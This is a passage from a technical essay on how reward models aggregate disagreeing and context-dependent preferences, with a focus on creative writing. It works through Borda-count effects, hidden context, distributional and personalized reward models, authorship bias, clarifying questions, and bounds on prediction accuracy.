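The result follows because, at the minimum of the loss, the reward model predicts as many wins for each response as that response had in the data. Against the same opponents, a response with a higher score has more predicted wins, so it also had more actual wins. The proof assumes unlimited data, pairs drawn uniformly at random, and a reward model flexible enough to give any response any score.

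A text's Borda count is also the average of its percentiles in the readers' individual rankings. A reader who ranks a story first therefore adds the same amount to its score whether she adores it or barely prefers it to the next one.

### A safe story and an experimental one

Suppose 60 percent of readers prefer a safe story to an experimental one by 1 unit of utility, and the other 40 percent prefer the experimental story by 5 units. Average utility is then higher for the experimental story by $0.4\times5-0.6\times1=1.4$ units.

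If readers always pick their favourite, the safe story wins 60 to 40. With only two stories, Borda count and majority vote give the same ranking, so the reward model scores the safe story higher, by $\log(60/40)$, or 0.41. A policy strongly optimized for this score would write almost only safe stories.

Now suppose that each reader chooses with logistic noise, as the Bradley–Terry model assumes. Readers who like the safe story by 1 choose it 73 percent of the time, and readers who like the experimental one by 5 choose the safe one only 0.7 percent of the time. The safe story's overall share is

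$$0.6\times0.731+0.4\times0.007=0.441$$

The experimental story now wins 56 to 44, although nobody's taste has changed. Readers with a mild preference make more mistakes than readers with a strong one, so the safe story loses more votes to noise than the experimental story does.

The amount of noise in readers' judgments also affects which story wins. If readers judged twice as precisely, so that the differences of 1 and 5 acted like 2 and 10, the safe story would win again, with about 53 percent. Developers have good reasons to want careful labelers, but training labelers to make fewer mistakes could change which story the policy learns to write, and in this example it would move the policy further from average utility.

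Siththaranjan and colleagues show that, under mild technical conditions, the learned ranking matches average utility if the variation caused by hidden context is independent and has the same distribution for every response. Fiction is unlikely to satisfy this, because some stories divide readers much more than others.

Their simulation numbered the options from 0 to 1 and made each option's average utility equal to its number. Everyone agreed on the value of options below 0.8. Half the simulated people valued each option above 0.8 at twice its number, and the other half valued it at zero. Ordinary preference learning closely followed Borda count and departed from average utility. The definition of Borda count implies that an uncontroversial option with an average utility of 0.5 wins 60 percent of its comparisons, while a divisive option with an average of 0.9 wins only 50 percent.

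Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that even with unlimited comparisons, no deterministic method can always recover the ranking of outputs by average utility. If readers always choose the story they prefer, a 60–40 split looks the same whether the minority prefers its story by 5 units of utility or by 0.5.

Average utility may not be the right standard, though. The unit of each reader's utility is arbitrary, so saying that one reader's preference is five times as strong as another's requires a way to compare utility between people. Borda count avoids this problem by using only ranks. Models with logistic noise do account for strength, but they infer it from how consistently a reader chooses, so a reader with mild but consistent preferences appears to have strong ones.

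Siththaranjan and colleagues give an example where ignoring the strength of people's preferences does harm. Most users of a college-admissions chatbot have high incomes and would slightly prefer not to read about a grant for low-income students. The few who need the grant need it badly, but training on pooled comparisons teaches the chatbot to mention the grant less. They also warn that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous. Either approach usually does less harm when the output is a story, where the main drawback of Borda count is that stories a minority loves tend to lose.

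### Why the other stories in the pool matter

Borda count doesn't always penalize the experimental story. In the earlier example with readers who make no mistakes, we can add a weak imitation of the experimental story to the pool. The 60 percent who like the safe story rank the experimental one second and the imitation last. The other 40 percent rank the experimental story first, the imitation second and the safe story last.

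The safe story still beats each of the others 60 to 40. But the experimental story wins 40 percent of its comparisons with the safe story and all of its comparisons with the imitation, so it averages 70 percent and the safe story averages 60. If every pair is equally common, adding the imitation, which is nobody's favourite, reverses the fitted Bradley–Terry model's ranking of the other two. The model now puts the experimental story first and predicts that readers would choose it over the safe one about 58 percent of the time, although they actually choose it 40 percent of the time.

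*Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) lists known weaknesses that reward-model training inherits from Borda count, including the failure to select a Condorcet winner, an option that beats every other head to head. The paper also cites an objection by Dai and Fleisig to treating training as an election. An election has a fixed list of candidates, whereas a language model can write an enormous range of outputs and changes as developers collect data. A story's score can therefore depend on how many weak imitations of it the language model wrote.

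Borda count also gives voters a reason to misreport their preferences. If the readers who like the safe story claim to prefer the imitation to the experimental story, the experimental story's average falls to 40 percent and the safe story comes first again. A contractor who sees a few random pairs has little opportunity to do this, but an organized group of users rating a public chatbot's responses might have more.

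### Twenty-five readers for each response

Preference datasets often have only a few labels per item, which makes it hard to see how much readers disagree. Jiang and colleagues collected 25 per item for part of Infinity-Chat, their dataset of open-ended queries. For each of 50 queries, annotators rated 15 responses from 1 to 5 and compared 10 pairs of responses, giving 18,750 ratings and 12,500 comparisons. Because language models often repeat themselves, the researchers sorted the responses to each query into 15 clusters and sampled one from each. The annotators, native English speakers recruited online, often disagreed. On some pairs, their answers were spread almost evenly from a strong preference for one response to a strong preference for the other.

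The researchers then compared average human judgments with the scores of six reward models that ranked highly on RewardBench, a benchmark for such models. Across the 750 rated responses, the overall correlation for reward models was 0.330, where 1 would mean perfect agreement and 0 would mean no relationship. The table gives the results for comparisons, for all 500 pairs and for two overlapping subsets of 375. One subset contains the pairs annotators most often called similar in quality, and the other contains the pairs they disagreed about most.

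| Reward model | All pairs | Most similar | Most disputed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu 3 8B RM | 0.404 | 0.268 | 0.220 |
| INF-ORM 70B | 0.246 | 0.204 | 0.167 |
| Skywork Gemma 27B | 0.172 | 0.102 | 0.094 |
| Nemotron 70B Reward | 0.164 | 0.153 | 0.067 |
| Skywork Gemma 27B v0.2 | 0.158 | 0.083 | 0.059 |
| QRM Gemma 27B | 0.054 | −0.001 | −0.022 |

The paper doesn't make clear whether these numbers are Spearman or Pearson correlations. Its captions call them Spearman correlations, which compare rank orders, but its main text and method description call them Pearson correlations, which measure how well a straight line fits.

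Every correlation in the table is lower on both subsets. Jiang and colleagues conclude that reward models match human judgment less well when responses are similarly good or when people disagree. But choosing items of similar quality lowers a correlation even if the reward model is just as accurate on them. Suppose a reward model's score is the true quality plus random error, and quality and error have the same standard deviation. The correlation between score and quality is then $1/\sqrt{2}$, or 0.71. If researchers keep only items whose quality has half the original standard deviation, the correlation falls to $0.5/\sqrt{0.5^2+1^2}$, or 0.45, although the model's errors are no larger.

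The paper's robustness checks on the ratings fit this explanation. When the researchers selected similar responses separately within each query, the reward models' correlation stayed between 0.28 and 0.33, close to the original 0.330. When they selected from all queries together, which also removes differences in average rating between queries, it fell to between 0.10 and 0.25. Halving the spread of quality would by itself lower a correlation of 0.33 to about 0.17. A narrower spread could therefore account for the drop, but the paper doesn't report how much each selection narrowed it, so the checks can't confirm this.

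Selecting disputed items has a similar effect. If 13 annotators prefer one response and 12 prefer the other with equal conviction, the average preference is close to zero, so a set of disputed pairs contains few with a clear winner. Averages are also less precise when people disagree. The average of 25 ratings spread evenly from 1 to 5 has a standard error of 0.28 points, compared with 0.10 when the ratings have a standard deviation of half a point.

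A better test would be to split the annotators into two groups and check how well one group's average predicts the other's on the same items. If agreement between the groups fell as much as the reward models' agreement did, the drop would be weak evidence of a problem specific to reward models.

The low correlations across all pairs are harder to dismiss. Jiang and colleagues also tested a much cruder measure, the probability an ordinary language model assigns to each response. Across 56 language models, its correlation with people's average preferences ranged from 0.31 to 0.46, higher than that of five of the six reward models. So the annotators' average preferences were partly predictable, and most of these reward models missed much of what could be predicted.

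### Is disagreement noise?

Lin, Hirota and colleagues (2026), in *Why Expert Alignment Is Hard*, argue that evaluators shouldn't treat disagreement as an error to remove. In their study, three experts from language-technology research and six from the IT industry scored AI-written business proposals for products based on patents. They scored each proposal on six dimensions, including technical validity, market size and innovativeness. Lin, Hirota and colleagues say that experts can apply different but reasonable standards, and that their disagreement often reflects "legitimate diversity in professional judgment."

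The evidence for this claim is limited. The paper doesn't report how often the experts agreed with one another. Its main evidence that their standards differ is how well a language model, LLaMA-3.1-8B, reproduced each expert's scores. Without any examples, the model matched one expert's scores exactly 34 percent of the time and another's only 2 percent. But an expert could agree with the model about which proposals were best and still have a low match rate by scoring every proposal lower.

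The experts also disagreed with their own earlier scores. When they rescored some proposals about three months later, 37.5 percent of the scores were unchanged, 25 percent fell by a point and 37.5 percent rose by a point. Some of the apparent diversity between experts may therefore come from individual experts scoring inconsistently. This result is uncertain, because the paper doesn't report how many scores were compared, and the percentages would fit a sample of just eight.

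As with apparent cycles, having the same people judge the same items again could show whether their differences persist. For stories, some probably do, since some readers like experimental fiction for decades and others never do. Neither study measures how much of the disagreement comes from lasting differences.

Jiang and colleagues defend average approval as a target even though their annotators disagreed. They argue that if two responses have similar average ratings, people collectively regard both as good, and a reward model that scores one far above the other trains the policy toward a needlessly narrow idea of quality. Ratings also contain information that comparisons lack. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that a model fitted by least squares to people's utilities, rather than to their choices, converges on average utility. In practice, people use rating scales differently, and a 1-to-5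 scale leaves little room to record a very strong preference.

The average also hides how divided readers are. A story that everyone rates 3 has the same average as one that half the readers rate 5 and half rate 1. Average approval is a reasonable way for a magazine to choose one story for all its subscribers. But when a chatbot writes a story for one person, only that person has to like it, and a score of 3 doesn't match any reader's rating of the divisive story. Since most chatbot requests are for one person, average approval is a poor target for much of what developers use reward models for.

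### What anonymous comparisons cannot reveal

If disagreement reflects lasting differences in taste, developers can model readers as a mixture of groups, each with its own reward function. Learning those functions generally requires more than single comparisons from anonymous readers, because different mixtures can produce exactly the same data.

Suppose half the readers of three stories rank them A, B, C and the other half rank them C, B, A. B is everyone's second choice. Now suppose half rank them A, C, B and the other half rank them B, C, A. B is now the favourite of half the readers and the least favourite of the other half. In both populations, readers split evenly on every pair of stories, so developers cannot distinguish the two populations from these splits, however many comparisons they collect.

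Logistic noise doesn't help distinguish two equal-sized groups with exactly opposite scores from readers who are all indifferent between the three stories. If the first group chooses A over B 80 percent of the time, the second does so 20 percent of the time, and the overall split is even, as it would be if every reader were indifferent. Assumptions about the noise and the number of groups can make some other mixtures identifiable, but not this one.

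Developers can avoid the problem by recording which comparisons came from the same reader. Anyone who prefers A to B also prefers B to C in the first population, but prefers C to B in the second. One reader's full ranking of three stories contains the same information. InstructGPT's developers had such rankings, but their training loss treated each pair separately and so didn't use this information.

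### Predicting a distribution of scores

Siththaranjan and colleagues propose a reward model that predicts a range of scores for each response, a method they call distributional preference learning. In one version, the model outputs a mean $\mu$ and a standard deviation $\sigma$ for each response, and the chance that readers prefer $a$ to $b$ is

$$P(a\succ b)=\Phi\left(\frac{\mu_a-\mu_b}{\sqrt{\sigma_a^2+\sigma_b^2}}\right)$$

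where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns the result into a probability. Another version predicts how likely each of several fixed scores is. The spread stands for differences between readers or other hidden context, so it doesn't shrink to zero as the data grows.

Such a model can learn about the spread from comparisons, without ratings. In the simulation described above, the divisive options won about half their comparisons with every uncontroversial option, whether that option was good or bad. A wide distribution can explain this but a single score can't, because an option with a middling score should beat bad options and lose to good ones. But if readers split evenly on every pair, as in both of the three-story populations, any spread fits the data equally well.

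The researchers tested the method on data from Anthropic in which half the comparisons reflected which response was more helpful and the other half which was less harmful. They combined the two halves without labeling which comparisons came from which half, and measured how much of the variation in utility the response itself accounted for. With the mean-and-variance version, this share was 89 percent for the helpfulness data and 77 percent for the harmlessness data. It was only 53 percent for the combined data, a sign that the model lacked information that affected the preferences.

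The researchers also used the predicted spread to make the model prefer harmful responses less often. On prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers, an ordinary reward model trained on the combined data preferred the harmful response 25.1 percent of the time. When the researchers judged each response by the bottom 1 percent of its distribution, the version with fixed scores preferred the harmful response 13.4 percent of the time. Accuracy on helpfulness fell slightly, from 68.2 to 66.2 percent.

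The same cautious rule would work badly for fiction. A story that some readers hate scores poorly at a low percentile, however much others love it, so a policy trained on that percentile would write stories that nobody minds. Training on a high percentile would favour stories that some readers love, regardless of how many others hate them. A predicted distribution shows developers how much readers disagree, but they still have to decide how to reduce it to a single training target.

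The formula is also limited because it draws the two scores independently. If the original and mended elegies both divide readers, they may both get wide distributions with similar means. The formula then predicts a nearly even split between them, as the Bradley–Terry model does, even if nearly everyone prefers the mended elegy.

### A separate score for each reader

A personalized reward model scores a response based on the reader as well as the prompt. It may have separate parameters for each reader or group, or it may use examples of a reader's past judgments. In the example of the safe and experimental stories, such a model could be used to give each reader her favourite. Compared with giving everyone the safe story, this would raise average utility by 2 units, while giving everyone the experimental story would raise it by 1.4.

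Lin and colleagues' results give an idea of how well this works with little data, although their models predicted scores for business proposals. Without examples from the expert, LLaMA-3.1-8B matched an expert's exact score 16 percent of the time, averaged over nine experts. Fine-tuning it separately on a small number of each expert's scores raised the average to 33 percent, but the benefit varied widely. Accuracy rose from 2 to 29 percent for one expert and stayed at 34 percent for another.

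The researchers also tried model editing, which makes small, targeted changes to a model's parameters. A single example raised average accuracy from 16 to 22 percent, and accuracy peaked at 25 percent after six examples. The gains were smallest on some of the dimensions that depend most on judgment. At its best, editing raised accuracy from 18 to 45 percent on technical validity, but only from 1 to 7 percent on innovativeness. If this pattern holds for stories, a personalized model might quickly learn that a reader dislikes long sentences and still fail to predict what she will find original.

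Accuracy fell for seven of the nine experts when the researchers added each expert's stated criteria to the background information they used for editing. The researchers suggest that experts rely partly on knowledge they can't put into words. They also note that the experts wrote their criteria after scoring the proposals, so the criteria may be rationalizations.

Personalization also has drawbacks that better training won't remove. Developers have to collect each reader's judgments and keep them linked to her, which raises privacy concerns that anonymous comparisons avoid. A new reader has no history, so the model has to use a pooled score or guess which existing readers she resembles. If readers are divided into groups, each score is a compromise among fewer people, but it is also learned from fewer comparisons. Even a single reader's scores are hard to predict if she changes them as often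 as these experts did.

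## Context that the prompt leaves out

A reward model that captures a reader's tastes may still lack information about what the text is for. For example, a user might ask a chatbot for a best man's toast, and the chatbot might write one version that is warm and plain and another that strings together every stock phrase of the genre. The first is better for a wedding, but the second is better if the user is writing a comic sketch about a terrible best man and didn't mention it in the request.

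### Judgments that further facts can reverse

The economist Amartya Sen called a value judgment basic if the person making it means it to apply in all conceivable circumstances. All others are non-basic, meaning that further facts could reverse them. In *Improving Context-Aware Preference Modeling for Language Models*, Pitis, Xiao and colleagues (2024) apply this distinction to preference data. They suggest that labelers make non-basic judgments in many comparisons, perhaps most. For example, the better answer to a medical question may depend on whether the person asking is a doctor.

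Most judgments of writing are non-basic too. Clear prose is usually better than muddled prose, but not in a feverish narrator's monologue. Correct spelling is usually better, except in places like a letter written by a six-year-old character. Even the mended elegy is worse than the original if the user teaches a poetry workshop and wants a draft with one weak line for the students to find. The principle that the better text is the one that suits its purpose holds everywhere, but only because it doesn't specify what suits the purpose.

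A judgment that some facts would reverse, which Sen calls non-basic, can still be reliable. Few people who ask for an elegy want a flawed one, so a reward model that prefers the corrected version will rarely be wrong. Sen's distinction is binary, but the harm to a reward model depends on how likely such facts are and how much they would change the judgment.

Requests often leave out important facts. In *Contextualized Evaluations*, Malaviya, Chang and colleagues (2024) used GPT-4o to sort 3,580 queries from five chatbot evaluation datasets. It labelled 76 percent of them open-ended, 19 percent subjective and 18 percent incomplete, with some queries in more than one category. Three language models then assessed whether each query needed more context, and all three classified 1,881 queries (53 percent) as needing it.

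### How a wrong guess reverses a verdict

Pitis and colleagues model a user who starts with an intent and picks a prompt to express it. In their model, utility depends on the intent and the response. Several intents can lead to the same prompt, so the prompt only partly states what the user wants. Further information, the context $z$, narrows the possibilities. They define a response's score for the prompt alone as its average over the contexts that the prompt leaves open:

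$$u(x,y)=\sum_z p(z\mid x)\,u\big((x,z),y\big)$$

Suppose there is a 70 percent chance that the user wants a sincere toast, in which case response A is better than response B by 2, and a 30 percent chance that the user wants satire, in which case A is worse by 4. Without further information, A is the better response by a narrow average margin of $0.7\times2-0.3\times4=0.2$.

Suppose a reward model has both of these leads exactly right but estimates the chances at 60 and 40 percent. It calculates $0.6\times2-0.4\times4=-0.4$ and ranks B higher. Its estimate is off by only ten percentage points, but that reverses the ranking because A is ahead only when the chance of sincerity is above two in three.

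Pitis and colleagues derive a general limit on such errors. Write $\Delta_z$ for A's true lead in context $z$ and $p_z$ for the true chance of that context, and put hats on the reward model's estimates. The error is the difference between the true average and the estimated one. Adding and subtracting $\sum_z p_z\hat\Delta_z$ splits it into two parts:

$$\sum_z p_z\Delta_z-\sum_z\hat p_z\hat\Delta_z=\sum_z p_z\big(\Delta_z-\hat\Delta_z\big)+\sum_z\hat\Delta_z\big(p_z-\hat p_z\big)$$

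The size of a sum is never more than the sizes of its terms added together, so

$$\big|\Delta-\hat\Delta\big|\;\le\;\sum_z p_z\big|\Delta_z-\hat\Delta_z\big|\;+\;\sum_z\big|\hat\Delta_z\big|\,\big|p_z-\hat p_z\big|$$

The first sum is the error in judging the responses within each context. The second is the error in guessing the context, which counts for more where the reward model scores the responses very differently.

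In the toast example, the first sum is zero because the reward model has both leads right. The second is $2\times0.1+4\times0.1=0.6$. The actual error, the distance from 0.2 to −0.4, is also 0.6, so the bound is exact. This happens because both probability errors lower A's calculated lead. Errors can also cancel. If the reward model also overestimated A's lead at a real wedding as 3, it would calculate $0.6\times3-0.4\times4=0.2$, which is exactly right, although the bound would allow an error of up to 1.4.

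The bound limits the error in the lead, so the error can change which response wins only when their scores are close. An error of 0.6 can reverse a lead of 0.2 but not a lead of 2. Even a reward model with no error picks A for everyone, so the three users in ten who want satire get the wrong toast.

Ordinary training doesn't calculate this average either, because it combines preferences by Borda count. If seven labelers in ten imagine a wedding, the rest imagine a sketch, and all of them choose with logistic noise, A wins 62 percent of the comparisons. The fitted reward model then gives A a lead of 0.5 instead of the average of 0.2.

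### A dataset of reversed preferences

The bound reduces the problem to guessing the context, but only if reward models judge well once they know it. When Pitis and colleagues began their work, no open dataset contained comparisons that depended strongly on context, so they had GPT-4 Turbo, then one of OpenAI's leading models, write such a dataset.

The researchers started with 42,000 prompts that had no explicitly correct answer. For each prompt, GPT-4 Turbo chose two criteria and wrote two responses, one clearly better by the first criterion and the other by the second. The researchers instructed it to make both responses good, choose criteria that reasonable people might adopt, and avoid direct opposites such as brevity and detail. GPT-4 Turbo then reviewed its own proposals, with instructions to reject doubtful ones. It also turned each criterion into a scenario that described who was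 asking and why, and the researchers filtered the scenarios in the same way.

One prompt is a request for a five-paragraph essay on why pineapple belongs on pizza. The better response covers vitamins and the history of the dish if a student needs the essay for a nutrition class, but sales and supply chains if the student is entering a business competition.

The finished dataset has 10,167 paired samples for training and 1,000 for testing. Each response is preferred in one of its two contexts, so a reward model that ignores context gets half the comparisons right. The table shows the percentage of comparisons that several models and people got right when they had the context. The people judged 100 samples of each kind.

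| Judge | Criterion given | Scenario given |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral RM (7B) | 86.7 | 74.9 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 90.1 | 74.8 |
| Llama 3 Instruct (70B) | 92.5 | 81.1 |
| Mistral CARM (7B) | 98.5 | 96.2 |
| People | 97.0 | 95.0 |

Mistral CARM is a version of Mistral RM that the researchers trained partly on this dataset. The other models did much worse with scenarios than with criteria. A criterion states what to look for, but with a scenario the model has to infer this from a description of the occasion. Users who explain a request are more likely to describe the occasion than to state a criterion.

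Part of Mistral CARM's advantage comes from being tested on samples that GPT-4 Turbo wrote in the same way as the training samples. On a dataset from another research group, Mistral CARM scored 78.7 percent, compared with 67.9 percent for Mistral RM. The comparisons were also designed to be easy. It is easier to tell an essay on vitamins from one on supply chains than to tell apart two toasts that may differ only in how dry the humor is.

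Some of the models barely changed their verdicts when given context that should have reversed them. The researchers took ordinary chatbot comparisons and added a note, much like the poetry teacher's request, saying that the user wanted bad examples and that poor responses should score higher. A model that followed the note would usually disagree with people's original choices. UltraRM, a 13-billion-parameter reward model, agreed with those choices 77 percent of the time without the note and 72 percent with it. GPT-4 Turbo's agreement fell from 72 to 39 percent.

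### What context changes in evaluation

Malaviya and colleagues supplied context as follow-up questions with answers. For the query "Is coffee good for you?", a follow-up might establish that the user has hypertension. Language models wrote these questions, and people who checked a sample considered about 76 percent of the sampled questions important.

Without context, an average of 66 to 71 percent of human evaluators sided with the majority on each comparison, depending on which two chatbots they compared. When both the chatbots and the evaluators had the context, the average was 74 to 76 percent. Three evaluators choosing at random between two responses would average 75 percent. The option of declaring a tie lowers this chance level, but human agreement was still weak in both conditions. The improvement is clearer for the panels of five LLM judges. Their agreement rose from between 64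 and 73 percent to between 75 and 81 percent when only the judges had the context, and five judges choosing at random would average 69 percent.

Context also changed which chatbot evaluators preferred. Without it, people preferred Gemini 1.5 Flash to GPT-4o by 49 percent to 40, with the rest ties. When both the chatbots and the evaluators had context, people preferred GPT-4o by 53 percent to 33. Most of this reversal came from GPT-4o writing better responses when it had more information about the user. When only the evaluators had context, people still preferred Gemini. The LLM judges, however, switched on the same responses from preferring Gemini by 53 percent to 39 to preferring GPT-4o by 54 percent to 46.

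When a prompt doesn't say who is asking, a chatbot's response may still suit some users more than others. Malaviya and colleagues had Gemini 1.5 Pro rate how relevant GPT-4o's default responses would be to different kinds of users. The ratings were highest for users from Western cultures, people with middle or high incomes, and young and middle-aged adults. Human ratings correlated moderately with Gemini's for age (0.65) and culture (0.53) but only weakly for income (0.28). Labelers who have to imagine the user may make similar assumptions, and a reward model trained on their choices would learn to score responses higher for fitting those assumptions.

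### Knowing a preference and knowing when it applies

A chatbot that remembers its users has context that the prompt leaves out, but it must decide when to use it. *PairPref* (Lu, Wu and Zhang, 2026) tests this with 1,227 pairs of situations. In each pair, the user's stored preference and request are the same, but the preference should guide the answer in only one situation. In one example, the stored preference is for single-origin pour-over coffee and nothing else, and the user asks what to buy at a market stall. The user can afford the pour-over in one situation, but in the other has only enough credit on a wristband for the self-serve urn.

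Lu and colleagues tested eight recent models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5. When the models wrote their own answers, both answers suited their situations in only 3.6 to 18.3 percent of pairs. The models applied the preference in both situations in 71 to 92 percent of pairs. In the coffee example, Claude Opus 5 told the user who had little credit to skip the urn and have coffee later at another shop.

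The models did better when they chose from four ready-made replies, with both choices right in 24 to 66 percent of pairs. These figures are not directly comparable with those for written answers, because Lu and colleagues excluded written answers that hedged between two options. But in pairs where a model chose correctly both times, it applied the preference in both of its written answers 72 to 92 percent of the time. This leaves some hope for reward models, because judging finished responses is closer to choosing than to writing.

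A stricter prompt, which distinguished whether a preference is true from whether it applies, raised GPT-6 Astra's success in writing from 17.9 to 26.8 percent. The situations are synthetic, another language model graded the written answers, and the topics include food, films and daily routines. Literary taste could easily cause the same mistake, since a user who loves experimental fiction may want a conventional eulogy for an uncle.

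### Who readers think wrote it

The best man will read the toast aloud as his own, and the guests will judge it assuming he wrote it. Labelers who compare toasts for a chatbot company probably assume that a chatbot wrote both.

*The Artificial Intelligence Disclosure Penalty*, by Raj, Berg and Seamans, reports 16 preregistered experiments with 27,491 participants, in which people rated creative writing lower when they believed that an AI model had written it or helped to write it. The researchers traced this to a loss of perceived authenticity. According to Michigan Ross' *Readers Less Favorable Toward AI-Generated Creative Writing, Berg Research Finds*, disclosing AI involvement lowered ratings of identical text by an average of 6.2 percent. Nothing the researchers tried reliably reduced the penalty, including describing the AI in more human terms and presenting the work as a collaboration.

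A smaller experiment, *Know Your Author* (Todasco and Cesare, 2026), found no reliable penalty for an AI label. Its 254 participants each read one of two very short stories by Claude 3.7 Sonnet. On a 7-point scale, the stories averaged 4.72 with a human author's name, 4.52 with an AI label and 4.37 with no author line. The 95 percent confidence interval for the difference between the human and AI labels runs from about −0.24 to 0.64. That range includes both zero and a 6 percent penalty (about 0.3 points), so the two results are compatible.

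The label did change how much work readers thought had gone into a story. They estimated that a story took 148 minutes to write when it was labeled as human-written and 6 minutes when it was labeled as AI-written. Readers who estimated more time also enjoyed the story more, although this correlation doesn't show that the estimate caused the enjoyment.

Haverals and Martin (2025), in *The human-authorship halo*, asked 556 people which of two passages better matched a given style. One passage came from Raymond Queneau's *Exercises in Style*, which retells the same trivial incident in 99 ways, and the other was GPT-4's attempt at the same exercise. Thirteen language models did the same task. The table shows how often each group chose GPT-4's passage.

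| Judges | No labels | True labels | Swapped labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 55.3% | 47.8% | 61.5% |
| Language models | 49.4% | 29.8% | 64.1% |

Swapping the authorship labels moved people's choices by 13.7 percentage points and the language models' choices by 34.3. An LLM judge's verdict on a poem can depend heavily on whether its prompt mentions who wrote the poem. Developers can leave out the author's identity, but the judge may then disagree with readers who have a belief about the author.

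A uniform penalty for AI authorship would hardly affect a reward model, because lowering every toast's score by the same amount leaves their order unchanged. The label causes trouble only if it affects some texts more than others. The evidence on this is mixed. Raj and colleagues varied the narrative perspective, among other things, without reliably changing the penalty, which suggests that it is fairly uniform. But Haverals and Martin found that evaluators sometimes treated the same feature as a merit or a fault depending on the label. In the toast, a clumsy joke about a flat the brothers once shared may charm guests who believe it is a real memory but seem pointless to a labeler who assumes a chatbot made it up.

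Ratings may not be the right measure of preference. Martin Abel of Bowdoin College ran an experiment in which 654 people assessed a short story labelled as either human-written or AI-generated. People rated the story lower when it was labelled AI-generated, but they spent as long reading it and were willing to pay as much to finish it. A reward model trained on their ratings would learn to penalize the AI label, while one trained on their reading time or willingness to pay would not.

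How much readers like a text may also influence who they think wrote it. *The author is dead, but what if they never lived?* (2025) reports an experiment in which readers rated AI-generated Czech poems higher on average than human ones, 2.0 against 1.4. It concludes that bias about authorship affects ratings more than authorship itself does. But readers who guess the author for themselves may attribute poems to humans because they like them, an effect that *Beauty Is Human* (2026) investigates. Experiments that assign the labels at random, such as those of Raj and Todasco, avoid this problem.

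### What the reader has already read

How a reader judges a text depends partly on what else she has read, and a prompt contains almost none of that. A metaphor that delights her in one story may annoy her by the fifth story that uses it. Haverals and Martin mention a related idea from literary theory, that readers bring "horizons of expectation" to a text, which come partly from their earlier reading.

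A reward model that ignores what a reader has already seen could misjudge how much she will value a story. Suppose a story with a striking metaphor is worth 3 to a reader the first time she meets the metaphor, and 1 less each time it returns. A story with a plain sentence in its place is always worth 1.5. Labelers who see the metaphor once will prefer it, which is correct for a first reading, but the reward model will score the story at 3 however often the reader has seen the metaphor. Over six stories, a policy that always uses the metaphor gives her only $3+2+1+0-1-2=3$ units of value. Always using the plain sentence gives her 9, and using the metaphor in the first two stories and the plain sentence in the other four gives her 11.

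The policy helps cause this problem. If heavy optimization leads it to favor one image across millions of stories, it changes what its readers have already read, and therefore the image's value to them. Readers may also encounter the image in texts other people generated with chatbots. This can happen to an individual reader within weeks, whereas a community's literary standards change slowly.

How quickly readers tire of such images is an empirical question, and repetition isn't always harmful. Children ask for the same story every night, and a refrain works because it repeats. A fixed reward model could account for both repetition that bores readers and repetition that pleases them if its inputs included the reader's history. A chatbot can record the stories it has written for a user, but it has no record of most of what the user has read.

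### How much context is enough

Adding context makes it easier to predict which response a reader will prefer. Pitis and colleagues consider an extreme case in which the context names the preferred response. Predicting the preference is then trivial, but finding the right context is as hard as writing the best response. With no context, the only difficulty is predicting the preference from the prompt.

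Pitis and colleagues conjecture a smooth trade-off between these extremes. Mistral CARM's results fit this conjecture, with accuracy of 98.5 percent for specific criteria, 96.2 percent for scenarios, and 80.3 percent for a general profile of the user. The comparison is imperfect because GPT-4 Turbo relabelled the test samples to fit the profiles.

A profile is less informative about any one request but applies to many requests. When GPT-4 Turbo inferred a profile from two of a simulated user's choices, Mistral CARM's accuracy rose from 53 to 64 percent. With 32 choices, it reached 76 percent. The simulated users were designed to have stable preferences, so real users' preferences would probably be harder to learn.

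In the real chatbot comparisons they tested, people had chosen between two responses without recording why. When GPT-4 inferred a context from the prompt and both responses, Mistral CARM's accuracy rose only from 77.2 to 78.1 percent. When GPT-4 was also given the person's choice, the context it wrote raised accuracy to 90.9 percent, but that context may simply reveal the answer, so the figure is not a realistic target. The small gain without the choice suggests that a language model can't recover much of the missing information from the prompt and responses alone.

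### Asking the user

A chatbot that doesn't know whether the toast is for a wedding or a sketch can ask. Always writing A gives the user an average gain of 0.2 over always writing B. If the chatbot asks first, it can write A for weddings and B for sketches, which raises the average gain to $0.7\times2=1.4$. Knowing the context therefore adds 1.2, and the chatbot should ask if the user would lose less than that in time and patience by answering.

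A chatbot that asked about every missing detail would be tiresome. In *Ask, Relax, or Act?*, Li, Lin and colleagues (2026) propose that a model should act if some action is acceptable whatever the missing details are, and ask if every possibility has an acceptable action but no single action is acceptable for all of them. They tested models on allocation, scheduling, apartment choice and matching, where software can compute the right decision exactly. GPT-6 Astra decided correctly 92.6 percent of the time, and 303 of its 321 errors came on tasks where it already had enough information to act. In a related test on paired tasks, spelling out the required form of the response raised the share of pairs with both decisions correct from 77 to 98 percent, so these errors depend partly on how the instructions are worded.

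This rule is harder to apply to writing, where responses are acceptable to different degrees. If only the best toast counts as acceptable, the rule requires a chatbot to ask a question even when the chance of satire is 1 percent and the answer is worth just 0.04. The chatbot could also write both toasts and let the user choose, which takes little work for a toast but a lot for a novel.

Reward models may also discourage useful questions. A labeler who compares a question with a finished toast doesn't see the better toast the question would have led to, so she may well prefer the finished one. Developers would need to have labelers compare whole conversations to value the question properly.

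The sketch writer can answer the question because she knows what she wants. The prompt and response alone are not enough input, but a fixed function that also received her purpose could score both toasts correctly. In principle, the function could also receive a reader's reading history and beliefs about who wrote the text, although nobody could supply the whole history.

Sometimes, though, the missing fact doesn't exist. A user who hasn't decided whether she wants sincerity or satire can't tell the chatbot which to write, and she may decide only after reading both drafts. Similarly, if the reader has no preference between the elegy and the ballad, even a complete account of her circumstances might not settle her choice. Asking her could lead her to form a preference, but until she does, a reward model has none to predict.

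## How well reward models predict readers' choices

Even a perfect reward model would sometimes mispredict a reader's choice, because readers disagree and prompts leave out much of what matters to them. An accuracy of 70 percent could be poor or close to the best possible, depending on how much readers disagree.

### The best possible accuracy

Suppose a reward model has to predict which of two stories a random reader will prefer, without knowing anything about the reader. It does best by always picking the story that most readers prefer. If a share $m$ of readers prefer that story, the prediction is right with probability $m$. Two random readers agree with each other with probability $m^2+(1-m)^2$, because they can both prefer the popular story or both prefer the other one. If $d$ is the popular story's lead, $m-(1-m)$, then

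$$\text{best accuracy}=\frac{1+d}{2},\qquad \text{agreement}=\frac{1+d^2}{2}$$

Now suppose two random readers agree on 65 percent of pairs. The average of $d^2$ over all pairs must then be 0.30. This doesn't settle the average of $d$, which determines the best accuracy, but it does limit it:

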